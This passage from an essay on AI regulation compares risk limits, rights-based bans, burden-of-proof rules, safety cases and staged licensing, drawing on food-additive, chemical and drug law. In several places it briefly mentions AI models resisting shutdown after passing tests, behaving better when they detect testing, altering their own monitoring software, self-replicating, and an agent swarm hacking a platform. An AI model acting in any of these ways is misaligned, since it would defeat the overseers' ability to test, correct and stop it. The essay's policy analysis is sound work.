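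That calculation assumes that holding back stops the harm and that the loss from a false alarm is only 10. An ineffective rule would not stop the harm, and the loss may exceed 10 if a rule stays in force after the evidence stops supporting it. Gibson and Tang, who study how to assess AI regulation, recommend erring on the side of caution but monitoring the results and reopening decisions as new information arrives. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to start now on building their capacity to respond. If governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

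AI companies faced this dilemma over biological weapons in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. They acted without proof of danger and could still keep most of the benefits of release, and Gardiner's argument is most persuasive in such situations. A company that had to cancel a release would give up far more, and most of the industry's safety commitments are voluntary.

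## Rules based on rights

A rights-based rule forbids or requires conduct because of what people are owed, whatever the probability of harm or the size of the benefits. Maximin and minimax regret also need no probabilities, but they still compare outcomes.

A rule requiring consent can be applied without estimating the probability of harm, which makes this kind of rule attractive when nobody can defend an estimate. For example, a hospital might want to test a drug on patients without telling them. The drug is very unlikely to hurt them, and the results could save a thousand lives. An official applying a risk limit would calculate the expected harm, find it tiny and approve the trial. Under a consent rule, the official would forbid the trial because the patients had not agreed to it, and running it would wrong them even if none of them were hurt.

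### What risk regulation leaves out

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly treated the harms of AI as risks to be reduced. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this choice brings commitments they may not recognise. Regulators who manage a technology's risks usually assume that people will use it, so they try to fix systems that perhaps nobody should deploy. They add up harms across a whole population, so benefits to many can hide severe harm to a few. They also concentrate on what they can count, such as wrong doses of medicine, and tend to neglect losses of privacy or dignity. Kaminski cites an example from the legal scholar Daniel Farber: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk, and so in effect treated an unknown probability as zero.

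Numbers can also hide value judgments. US regulators settled on a factor of 100 to apply animal studies of carcinogens in food to humans, which looked scientific but rested largely on intuition. Kaminski still considers risk regulation a good enough fit for AI in many ways, but wants lawmakers to correct for its blind spots.

The digital rights group Access Now published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* in February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. The group objected that a risk-based law lets companies weigh their own interests against other people's rights, and that companies have a motive to play the risks down. European data protection law, by contrast, gives people rights over their data however small the risk from a particular use. Access Now wanted every developer or user of an AI system to show that the system did not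 violate human rights. It called for a ban on a few uses, such as identifying people by their faces in public places, because it thought no safeguard would be enough.

Access Now overstates the contrast when it calls rights non-negotiable. European human rights law makes a few rights absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, but governments may limit most others, including privacy and free expression, if the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Judging proportionality involves weighing, but the government has to justify the interference and cannot do so merely by showing that total benefits exceed total harms.

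### The Delaney Clause

Under the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not treat a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or how useful the additive is. Congress later passed similar clauses for colourings and animal drugs. The Delaney Clause works like a rights-based rule, although it doesn't mention rights, because it forbids anyone to put a carcinogen in other people's food, however small the danger.

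This suited the science of the time, because researchers could see whether a substance gave rats tumours but had no accepted way to estimate how many people a trace of it would kill.

The first major test came on 9 March 1977, when the FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin because a Canadian study had confirmed that it caused cancer in rats. Merrill's *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978) recounts that the public was incredulous, and members of Congress demanded changes to the law. Opponents of the ban pointed out that the rats' diet was 5% saccharin, the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025). Saccharin was also the only artificial sweetener left on the market, so diabetics had nothing to replace it with. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that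 the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and the government's National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of carcinogens, as the trade magazine Food Engineering reported.

Meanwhile, chemists were learning to detect ever smaller traces. If a food contains one part per billion of a carcinogen, a laboratory that can detect only ten parts per billion will miss it, while one that can detect a part per trillion will find it, so the same food becomes illegal when the equipment improves.

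The rule for animal drugs let farmers give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat, so the standard could become stricter as tests improved. The FDA tried to prevent this by defining "no residue" as any amount too small to pose a significant risk. In a *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995), the Justice Department told the agency that it could not use this definition, because any residue of carcinogenic concern revealed by the test would violate the "no residue" requirement.

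By then, regulators had spent two decades looking for a way around the Delaney clause. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, the FDA's former chief counsel Cooper describes how the agency grew more confident in quantitative risk assessment from the early 1970s on. It eventually approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals because it considered a lifetime risk below one in a million too small to matter. Cane's *Public Citizen v. Young* gives the estimated risk as one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers and the orange one about a hundredth of a cancer. A federal appeals court still ruled against the FDA in 1987, finding "with some reluctance", in the opinion published by Justia, that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

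The same argument failed for pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed residues of benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin in processed food before there was evidence that these pesticides caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but continued to allow the residues because it considered the risk negligible. Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) records that another appeals court held this unlawful too.

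The Delaney clause covered pesticides unevenly. For raw crops, the EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks, so the same chemical could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in ketchup. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) called this the Delaney paradox. Osteen, in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, adds that a rule that forbids comparing a pesticide with its alternatives can increase other health or environmental risks. The clause may have been less of a burden than its reputation suggests, since EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that it affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 pesticide uses on food.

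In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, as Cross explains in *The Consequences of Consensus* (1997). *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause* (MacArthur, 1996) reports that both chambers approved the change unanimously. It replaced the clause's absolute rule for residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which applied to both raw and processed food. For carcinogens, the EPA usually took this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million or less.

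The clause still applies to additives. In 2018 it forced the FDA to withdraw approval of several synthetic flavourings, and FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* describes the agency's "evident distaste" at doing so. In January 2025 the agency withdrew approval of the dye Red No. 3, although it said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in people. The rule has been enforced where manufacturers could easily do without the substance, and relaxed where consumers or farmers could not. Gardiner's defence of maximin is also strongest when people give up little by being cautious.

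### The dam and the snail darter

An absolute rule can also stop a project that is almost complete. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise an endangered species. That year a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the federal Tennessee Valley Authority was about to flood. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam, although the government had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to weigh the value of the fish against that of the dam.

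Congress responded within months by creating a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, which could exempt a project after weighing its benefits. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam was not worth even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and the reservoir flooded the valley. The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the government took it off the list of protected species in 2022.

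When officials finally counted the costs, they sided with the fish, and Congress overruled them as well, so ignoring costs does not fully explain why absolute rules fail. The rule did make the exception public, because an agency could not quietly decide that one species was negligible and elected politicians had to vote for the dam.

### A right not to be put at risk

The secret drug trial certainly wrongs its patients, because it uses them without their consent, whereas most dangerous activities only might harm someone. If people have a right not to be killed, they presumably also have some right not to be exposed to a chance of death. But a right against all such risk would forbid nearly everything, including driving to work past pedestrians and lighting a gas stove in a block of flats.

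In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. He doubted that a theory of natural rights could give a principled cut-off. A cut-off of one in a million would also have the strange result that a company could expose 300 million people to a slightly smaller risk of death, expect to kill almost 300 of them, and violate nobody's rights. And a cut-off is no use when nobody knows the probability of the harm.

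Nozick proposed that a community may prohibit a risky activity but must sometimes compensate the people who have to give it up. Someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving loses something important in most people's lives, and should get help with the cost of other transport. The community owes nothing to someone barred from playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers, or to a manufacturer who has to stop using an unusually dangerous process. Training a frontier model seems closer to the manufacturer's process than to driving. The comparison would help settle what a government owed a company after a ban, but not how dangerous the activity must be before a ban is justified.

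In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept the risk from lorries because lorries also deliver their food. A factory that pollutes a village without benefiting its residents does not meet this condition, however large its profits.

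Under Hansson's principle, a developer whose model might escape human control has to justify the risk to people who will never use it, and large total benefits are not enough. The developer could reply that new medicines would help those people too, but to assess this reply, those people would need some idea of how likely the medicines and the disaster are. The principle therefore still requires judgments of probability, but it prevents a developer from offsetting one person's danger with another person's gain.

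### What the EU AI Act forbids

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on how risky a system's use is, but Article 5 bans some practices outright. It originally had eight prohibitions, which Fry summarises in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025). Two more have applied since 2 December 2026, and the list now covers:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
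- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions
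- live biometric identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing terrorist attacks
- generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent
- generating child sexual abuse material

Some of these bans are close to pure rights-based rules. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions breaks the law even if nobody suffers and productivity rises. The bans on manipulation and exploitation, however, apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

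The newest bans still depend on probability when a product has many uses. An app designed to undress people in photographs is easy to forbid because that is its purpose, but an ordinary image generator may do the same thing if a user asks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids a company to supply such a generator if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes these images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so the rule limits risk without setting a number. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the rule covers providers of general-purpose generative AI.

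Legislators justified the bans in the regulation as proportionate limits on free expression and the freedom to do business. They thus weighed the competing interests before they wrote the rule, so an official dealing with an app built to digitally undress people does not have to weigh them again.

Scholars disagree about how far European AI law rests on rights. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) attribute the law to Europe's culture, politics and history, and reject the common view that rights fundamentally drive it. Leufer argues in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act protects people less well because it abandoned the rights-based approach of data protection law. The digital rights network EDRi notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits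 at home, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bans protect universal rights.

None of the ten prohibitions mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The EU has separate powers over general-purpose models to address these dangers.

### International red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025), signed by more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers do not endorse a particular list, but their examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation.

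On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They are unlikely to meet that deadline. Two days later, a UN committee voted on a draft that would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. The United States and the European Union had both objected to the draft.

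Agreement may be easier if the wording is open to interpretation, because signatories could accept it and still disagree about which systems it prohibits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to define risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Several of the campaign's examples also contain conditions, such as a ban on the "uncontrolled" release of hacking agents.

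### Harms that nobody intends

A prohibition works best when the forbidden act can only happen by choice and an inspector can recognise it without predicting the future. The frontier harms differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Harm | Conduct a law could forbid | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war started by a machine | Giving an AI system authority to launch | An AI system gives a human commander a false warning |
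| Biological attack | Supplying a model designed to help make pathogens | A user gets round the safeguards of a general-purpose model |
| Mass surveillance | Identifying everyone in a public place | Police stretch an exception for terrorism |
| Loss of control | Running a model with no tested means of stopping it | A model passes the test and later resists |

Loss of control is the hardest to prohibit because nobody decides to bring it about. A law against it could be enforced only after it had happened, when there might be nobody able to enforce it. Smaller accidents raise the same difficulty, such as the July 2026 hack of an open-source platform by a swarm of OpenAI agents, which Citizen Digital recalls in *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A rule against ordering such an attack would not apply if nobody ordered it. The EU's new ban on using AI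 to make intimate images has the same gap, since it covers only people who use a system for that purpose.

Lawmakers could forbid capabilities instead, but they would face the Delaney problem. Any model that is good at running computers can probably copy files, including its own. As models improve and testers get better at finding what models can do, more of them will count as capable of self-replication, whether or not they are likely to attempt it. Governments would have to halt much of the industry or exempt models that seemed safe enough.

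Bans on particular actions are more practical. A law could prohibit a developer from letting a model change the software that monitors it, or from running a model on computers that no person can switch off. An inspector could check compliance with both rules without forecasting harm. Like a ban on smoking in a fuel depot, such rules are sensible without any risk calculation, but they do not prevent every accident.

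The campaign's "termination principle" goes further and would forbid developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of it. Checking compliance requires predicting how a system would behave in a situation that nobody would want to create. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, written by an international group of scientists, would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line. It suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer who failed to provide convincing evidence would be in breach even if the system was safe.

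## Who must prove that a product is safe

IDAIS would put the burden of proof on AI developers, meaning that they must supply the evidence and the decision goes against them if it is not enough. Lawmakers can set each part of this burden separately: who supplies the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if there is none.

One law might make the manufacturer of a new dye pay for every test and hand over the results, yet allow sales unless the government proves the dye dangerous. If the tests are inconclusive, the dye stays on the market. Another law might have a government laboratory do the testing but forbid sales until the results are reassuring. The same inconclusive tests would then keep the dye off the market. Under either law, officials might ask for one clean study or ten.

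### How sure a regulator needs to be

Suppose that approving a harmful product causes a loss of 99 and refusing a harmless one causes a loss of 1. If the probability of harm is *p*, approval has an expected loss of 99*p*. Refusal has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, because it is a mistake only if the product is harmless. The official should therefore approve only if 99*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which is true when the probability of harm is below 1%.

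In general, the cut-off for the probability that a product is unsafe is the harm from wrongly refusing it divided by the sum of the harms from wrongly refusing and wrongly approving it. Wrongly refusing a drug for a fatal disease does more harm, so the cut-off is higher. If wrongly approving the drug has a harm of 70 and wrongly refusing it has a harm of 30, the cut-off rises to 30%, and the official can accept much weaker evidence of safety.

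The official still needs a value of *p* to compare with the cut-off, and under deep uncertainty nobody has one. The burden of proof provides a default instead. If the developer has the burden, the official acts as if *p* were above 1% and refuses the product. If the government has it, the official acts as if *p* were below 1% and allows the product to go on sale. If one mistake would do much more harm than the other, that is a reason to prefer the default that avoids it, but people who think that refusal could also end in disaster will dispute how the harms compare.

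Strong evidence can make the starting estimate matter less. Suppose harmless products always pass a certain test and harmful ones pass one time in 200. Before the test, one official thinks a product has a 50% chance of being harmful, and another thinks the chance is 5%. If the product passes, the first official should lower the estimate to about 0.5% and the second to about 0.03%, so both would approve it without having to agree on a starting estimate. But they need to know how often harmful products pass, which testers usually learn by trying the test on products that have already hurt someone.

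### When the regulator must prove danger

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government for chemicals already in use. Companies had to submit new chemicals to the EPA for review, but tens of thousands of existing ones stayed on the market without any safety testing (Rothschild, *Unreasonable Risk*, 2023). To restrict one of these, the EPA had to find that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", a term Congress left undefined.

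The EPA needed data to show that a chemical posed a risk, but it could order a company to produce data only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement for decades. *Chemical Regulation*, by the GAO official Stephenson (2006), reports that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. By 2009, the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals under the Act, according to the GAO.

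The Supreme Court imposed a similar burden on workplace regulators in a 1980 benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The agency had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels but little evidence about exposure at 10 ppm. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

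The Court's main opinion rejected this policy and required OSHA to show first that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. He allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions and did not demand precise figures. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

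OSHA then estimated the risk numerically and in 1987 issued the same benzene limit of 1 part per million. It could do this because people had worked with benzene for decades and researchers could count the leukaemia cases among them. A regulator who had to show a significant risk of losing control of an AI system would have no such cases to count.

### The asbestos ban

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case under the 1976 Act because it was widely known to be dangerous. The agency began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 lives, after discounting future ones, and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $3 million to $5.4 million per life.

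Manufacturers sued over the EPA's asbestos ban, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a total ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save. The judges held that it had to start with the mildest measure and show why each one was inadequate before considering a stricter one. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also declined to assess the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which were carcinogens.

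The EPA had counted lives saved for only 13 years and described any saved later as an unquantified benefit. The judges pointed out that a worker aged 20 would still be at risk for more than 30 years after the count stopped. They accepted that unquantifiable benefits might decide a close case, but would not let them justify costs of any size. This makes a costly restriction almost impossible to defend when nobody can quantify the harm at all.

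The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the Act for decades, and many lawyers and politicians concluded that the burden was too heavy for any agency to meet. Rothschild disputes this using the EPA's internal records. The White House budget office caused much of the delay by intervening after the asbestos industry lobbied it. EPA officials also left out risks to the general public, excluded known diseases, and refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. Rothschild argues that with a fuller analysis the ban would have passed a cost-benefit test. More recent estimates put American deaths from asbestos at over 40,000 a year, mostly from exposure long ago, so the agency's figure of 148 does seem too low. But Rothschild's argument depends on deaths that someone could have counted.

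### The reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, only when it chooses what to do about it. The agency no longer has to find the least burdensome rule, and it can now order tests without first showing a risk. Before the reform, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA had not objected within 90 days, but now it has to wait for a decision. In return, Congress limited the states' power to regulate chemicals that the EPA had assessed.

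For existing chemicals, the EPA still bears the burden of proof. Nine and a half years after the reform, no court had ruled on a restriction made under the full new procedure, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, in its first such ruling, struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, on 15 September 2026.

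The rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and restricted the other 13. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones 2026) explains that the agency had judged the chemical as a whole, while the court wanted proof of unreasonable risk for each use. The agency had also assumed that workers wore no protective equipment, and the court found too little evidence for that assumption.

Two months later, the EPA's 2024 ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American industry still used, survived a challenge in the same court. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, Gelman (2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. But in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit never considered whether the EPA had proved its case. The agency won, after 37 years, because its opponents failed to meet their own burden of proof. People who challenge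 a rule must show that it injures them, and neither the industry associations that wanted a weaker rule nor the unions and doctors who wanted a stronger one had done so properly.

The EPA can also lose in court for regulating too little. In a case about the flame retardant decaBDE, another appeals court found that the agency lacked evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). An agency that bears the burden of proof whether or not it regulates may be unable to defend any decision when it has little evidence.

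### No data, no market

The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, has the opposite default. Under an article headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a chemical per year until it has registered the chemical and supplied information about its hazards. Chemicals already on the market had to meet the same requirement, in stages that ended in 2018. The amount of information depends on how much the company makes or imports:

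| Tonnes per year | Main information on health |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties and short-term toxicity, with less for many older chemicals |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day animal study, a first check for effects on reproduction, and a safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day animal study and a study of effects on unborn young |
| Over 1,000 | Also fuller studies of reproduction, and sometimes of cancer |

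Tonnage is a crude substitute for exposure, but an inspector can check it without estimating any risk. The tonnage bands also keep the cost of testing in proportion to sales. If tests cost €1 million, a company that sells 1,000 tonnes a year can recover that over ten years by adding €100 to the price of each tonne, while a company that sells ten tonnes would have to add €10,000. Before the law passed, the European Commission expected registration and testing to cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years.

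REACH goes further for chemicals of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. As GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) explains, companies need authorisation to use these and generally have to show that they can control the risks. The EU also authorises some uses because their benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. For most other chemicals, the authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk before restricting a use, so the burden of proof has only partly shifted to companies.

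Companies registered more than 20,000 chemicals by the 2018 deadline, but many of the files were poor. In 2015 German government reviewers examined files on chemicals made in the largest quantities and judged that more than half broke the rules in at least one respect. Some companies had skipped a required study and argued, without enough support, that results from a similar chemical could be used instead. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 files, which it had picked because they looked weak, and found that about three quarters lacked important safety information.

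The chemicals mostly stayed on sale while the agency asked for corrections. Even a company that follows the rules can register with a plan for the larger animal studies and sell the chemical before doing them. For years the agency had to check only 5% of the files in each band, so a company needed a file to reach the market, but nobody was likely to read it closely. The EU raised the share to 20% after the failures came to light.

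Rothschild considers the European approach much more successful than the American one. It has produced more information, and companies rather than taxpayers have paid for most of it. Whether it has made Europeans healthier is much harder to establish. A regulator that copied REACH for AI would need enough staff to read the files and the power to withdraw a product whose file was inadequate.

### Safety cases

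In some dangerous industries, a company meets its burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator has to explain why its particular platform is safe, rather than just comply with a list of rules written for every platform.

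A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For frontier AI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list three types of argument that developers typically use:

- An inability argument holds that the model cannot do the harm. The developer might show that novices who use the model get no further towards making a pathogen than novices with a search engine.
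- A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. The developer might have testers make the model behave as badly as they can, and count how often the monitoring software catches it.
- An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

Inability arguments are the simplest to check, but they stop working as models improve. In 2025, AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they could no longer use an inability argument and had to rely on safeguards. An alignment argument is the hardest to support, because it is about what a model would do in situations that testers may not have thought of.

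Several researchers want governments to require this kind of evidence. In 2024 a group led by Akash Wasil proposed "affirmative safety", under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that they keep certain risks below acceptable limits. If those limits are probabilities, developers would have to produce the estimates that nobody can make. No developer could prove that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban until the science improves, which some supporters would welcome. A government that wanted a demanding licence rather than a ban would have to specify what evidence it would accept, such as particular tests and safeguards.

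Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and set out to document this rather than test it. A company that writes its own safety case has the same temptation, so someone independent needs to look for flaws.

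### Can anyone prove a negative?

Regulators normally ask companies to show that harm could occur no more often than some limit, which is a weaker demand than proof that a product will never do harm. Companies often object that nobody can prove a negative. It is true that nobody can show with certainty that a product will never do harm, but this would count equally against approving aircraft.

Testers can set an upper limit on a system's failure rate without seeing a failure. If a system fails in 1% of uses, the chance that it gets through 300 independent tests without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tests gives the limit at this confidence level. To show a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without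 a failure.

The calculation works only if the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Defenders of shifting the burden of proof to companies therefore reply that a company need only prove safety for a stated use. A developer who wants to sell a system that transcribes doctors' notes can test it on thousands of real recordings, and does not have to show that it could safely run a power station.

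The reply is strong for narrow products but much weaker for frontier models, which developers sell on their ability to do almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such a model's abilities depend on how users prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it. Safety standards also expect a company to consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer could state a narrow use and block all others, but users often get round such blocks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

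Stating what a model is for does even less to prevent loss of control, which could begin inside the developer's company before the model has any customers. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in real use, which weakens the evidence from any test.

Because of these difficulties, a developer's proof will cover some harms and uses far better than others. A regulator could approve only the uses that the evidence covers, provided that the developer can restrict users to those uses. The difficulties do not justify returning the burden of proof to the government, which would have the same trouble proving danger and less access to the model.

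### How companies' own frameworks score

Most leading AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks and responding if a model becomes dangerous. These frameworks are the closest the industry has come to promising to prove safety before going ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

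Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
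| Oversight and decision-making | 20% | 75% |

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The reviewers also think a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. Nobody could defend such a figure for loss of control, and it would be odd to penalise a company for not inventing one. But the companies offered little in its place. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or not. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

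The weak oversight scores are harder to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or give auditors access without estimating the probability of harm. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The frameworks are especially vague about what happens when the evidence is missing. Many companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, and often do not specify who would decide. Several measure their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to consider a pause.

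## Approval in stages, as practised for medicines

Under staged licensing, each permission allows wider use only after evidence from the stage before. A drug company must have laboratory evidence before it gives a new medicine to anyone. It may then give the medicine to a few dozen people, and later to hundreds and thousands, but only if the results so far are good enough. The United States adopted its version in response to two disasters.

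### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 240 gallons in 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Together they had drunk less than six gallons, and FDA inspectors and local officials recovered the rest.

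No law required the company to test the drug. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the drug contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had labelled it a "solution", the product would have been legal. The agency's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that manufacturers were bringing out untried drugs almost daily and that "the damage to public health cannot accurately be estimated". He proposed a law requiring every medicine to be safe when used as directed.

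Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The law changed the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, describes the new system as approval before sale. But a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

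That default nearly let thalidomide, a sedative, onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application in 1960 and repeatedly returned it as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it caused more than 10,000 cases worldwide. Kelsey kept it off the market, but American patients still received it in an unregulated trial. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 Americans took it, and 17 affected babies were born in the United States.

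The 1962 law closed both gaps. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug and its permission to test one in people, who had to give informed consent. Congress also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, although this had little to do with thalidomide. The evidence typically came from two well-designed controlled trials, according to *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*.

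### From animals to pharmacies

The sequence that followed is still in use, with these typical numbers:

| Step | People exposed | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | A safe-looking first dose, a trial plan, and 30 days without an FDA objection |
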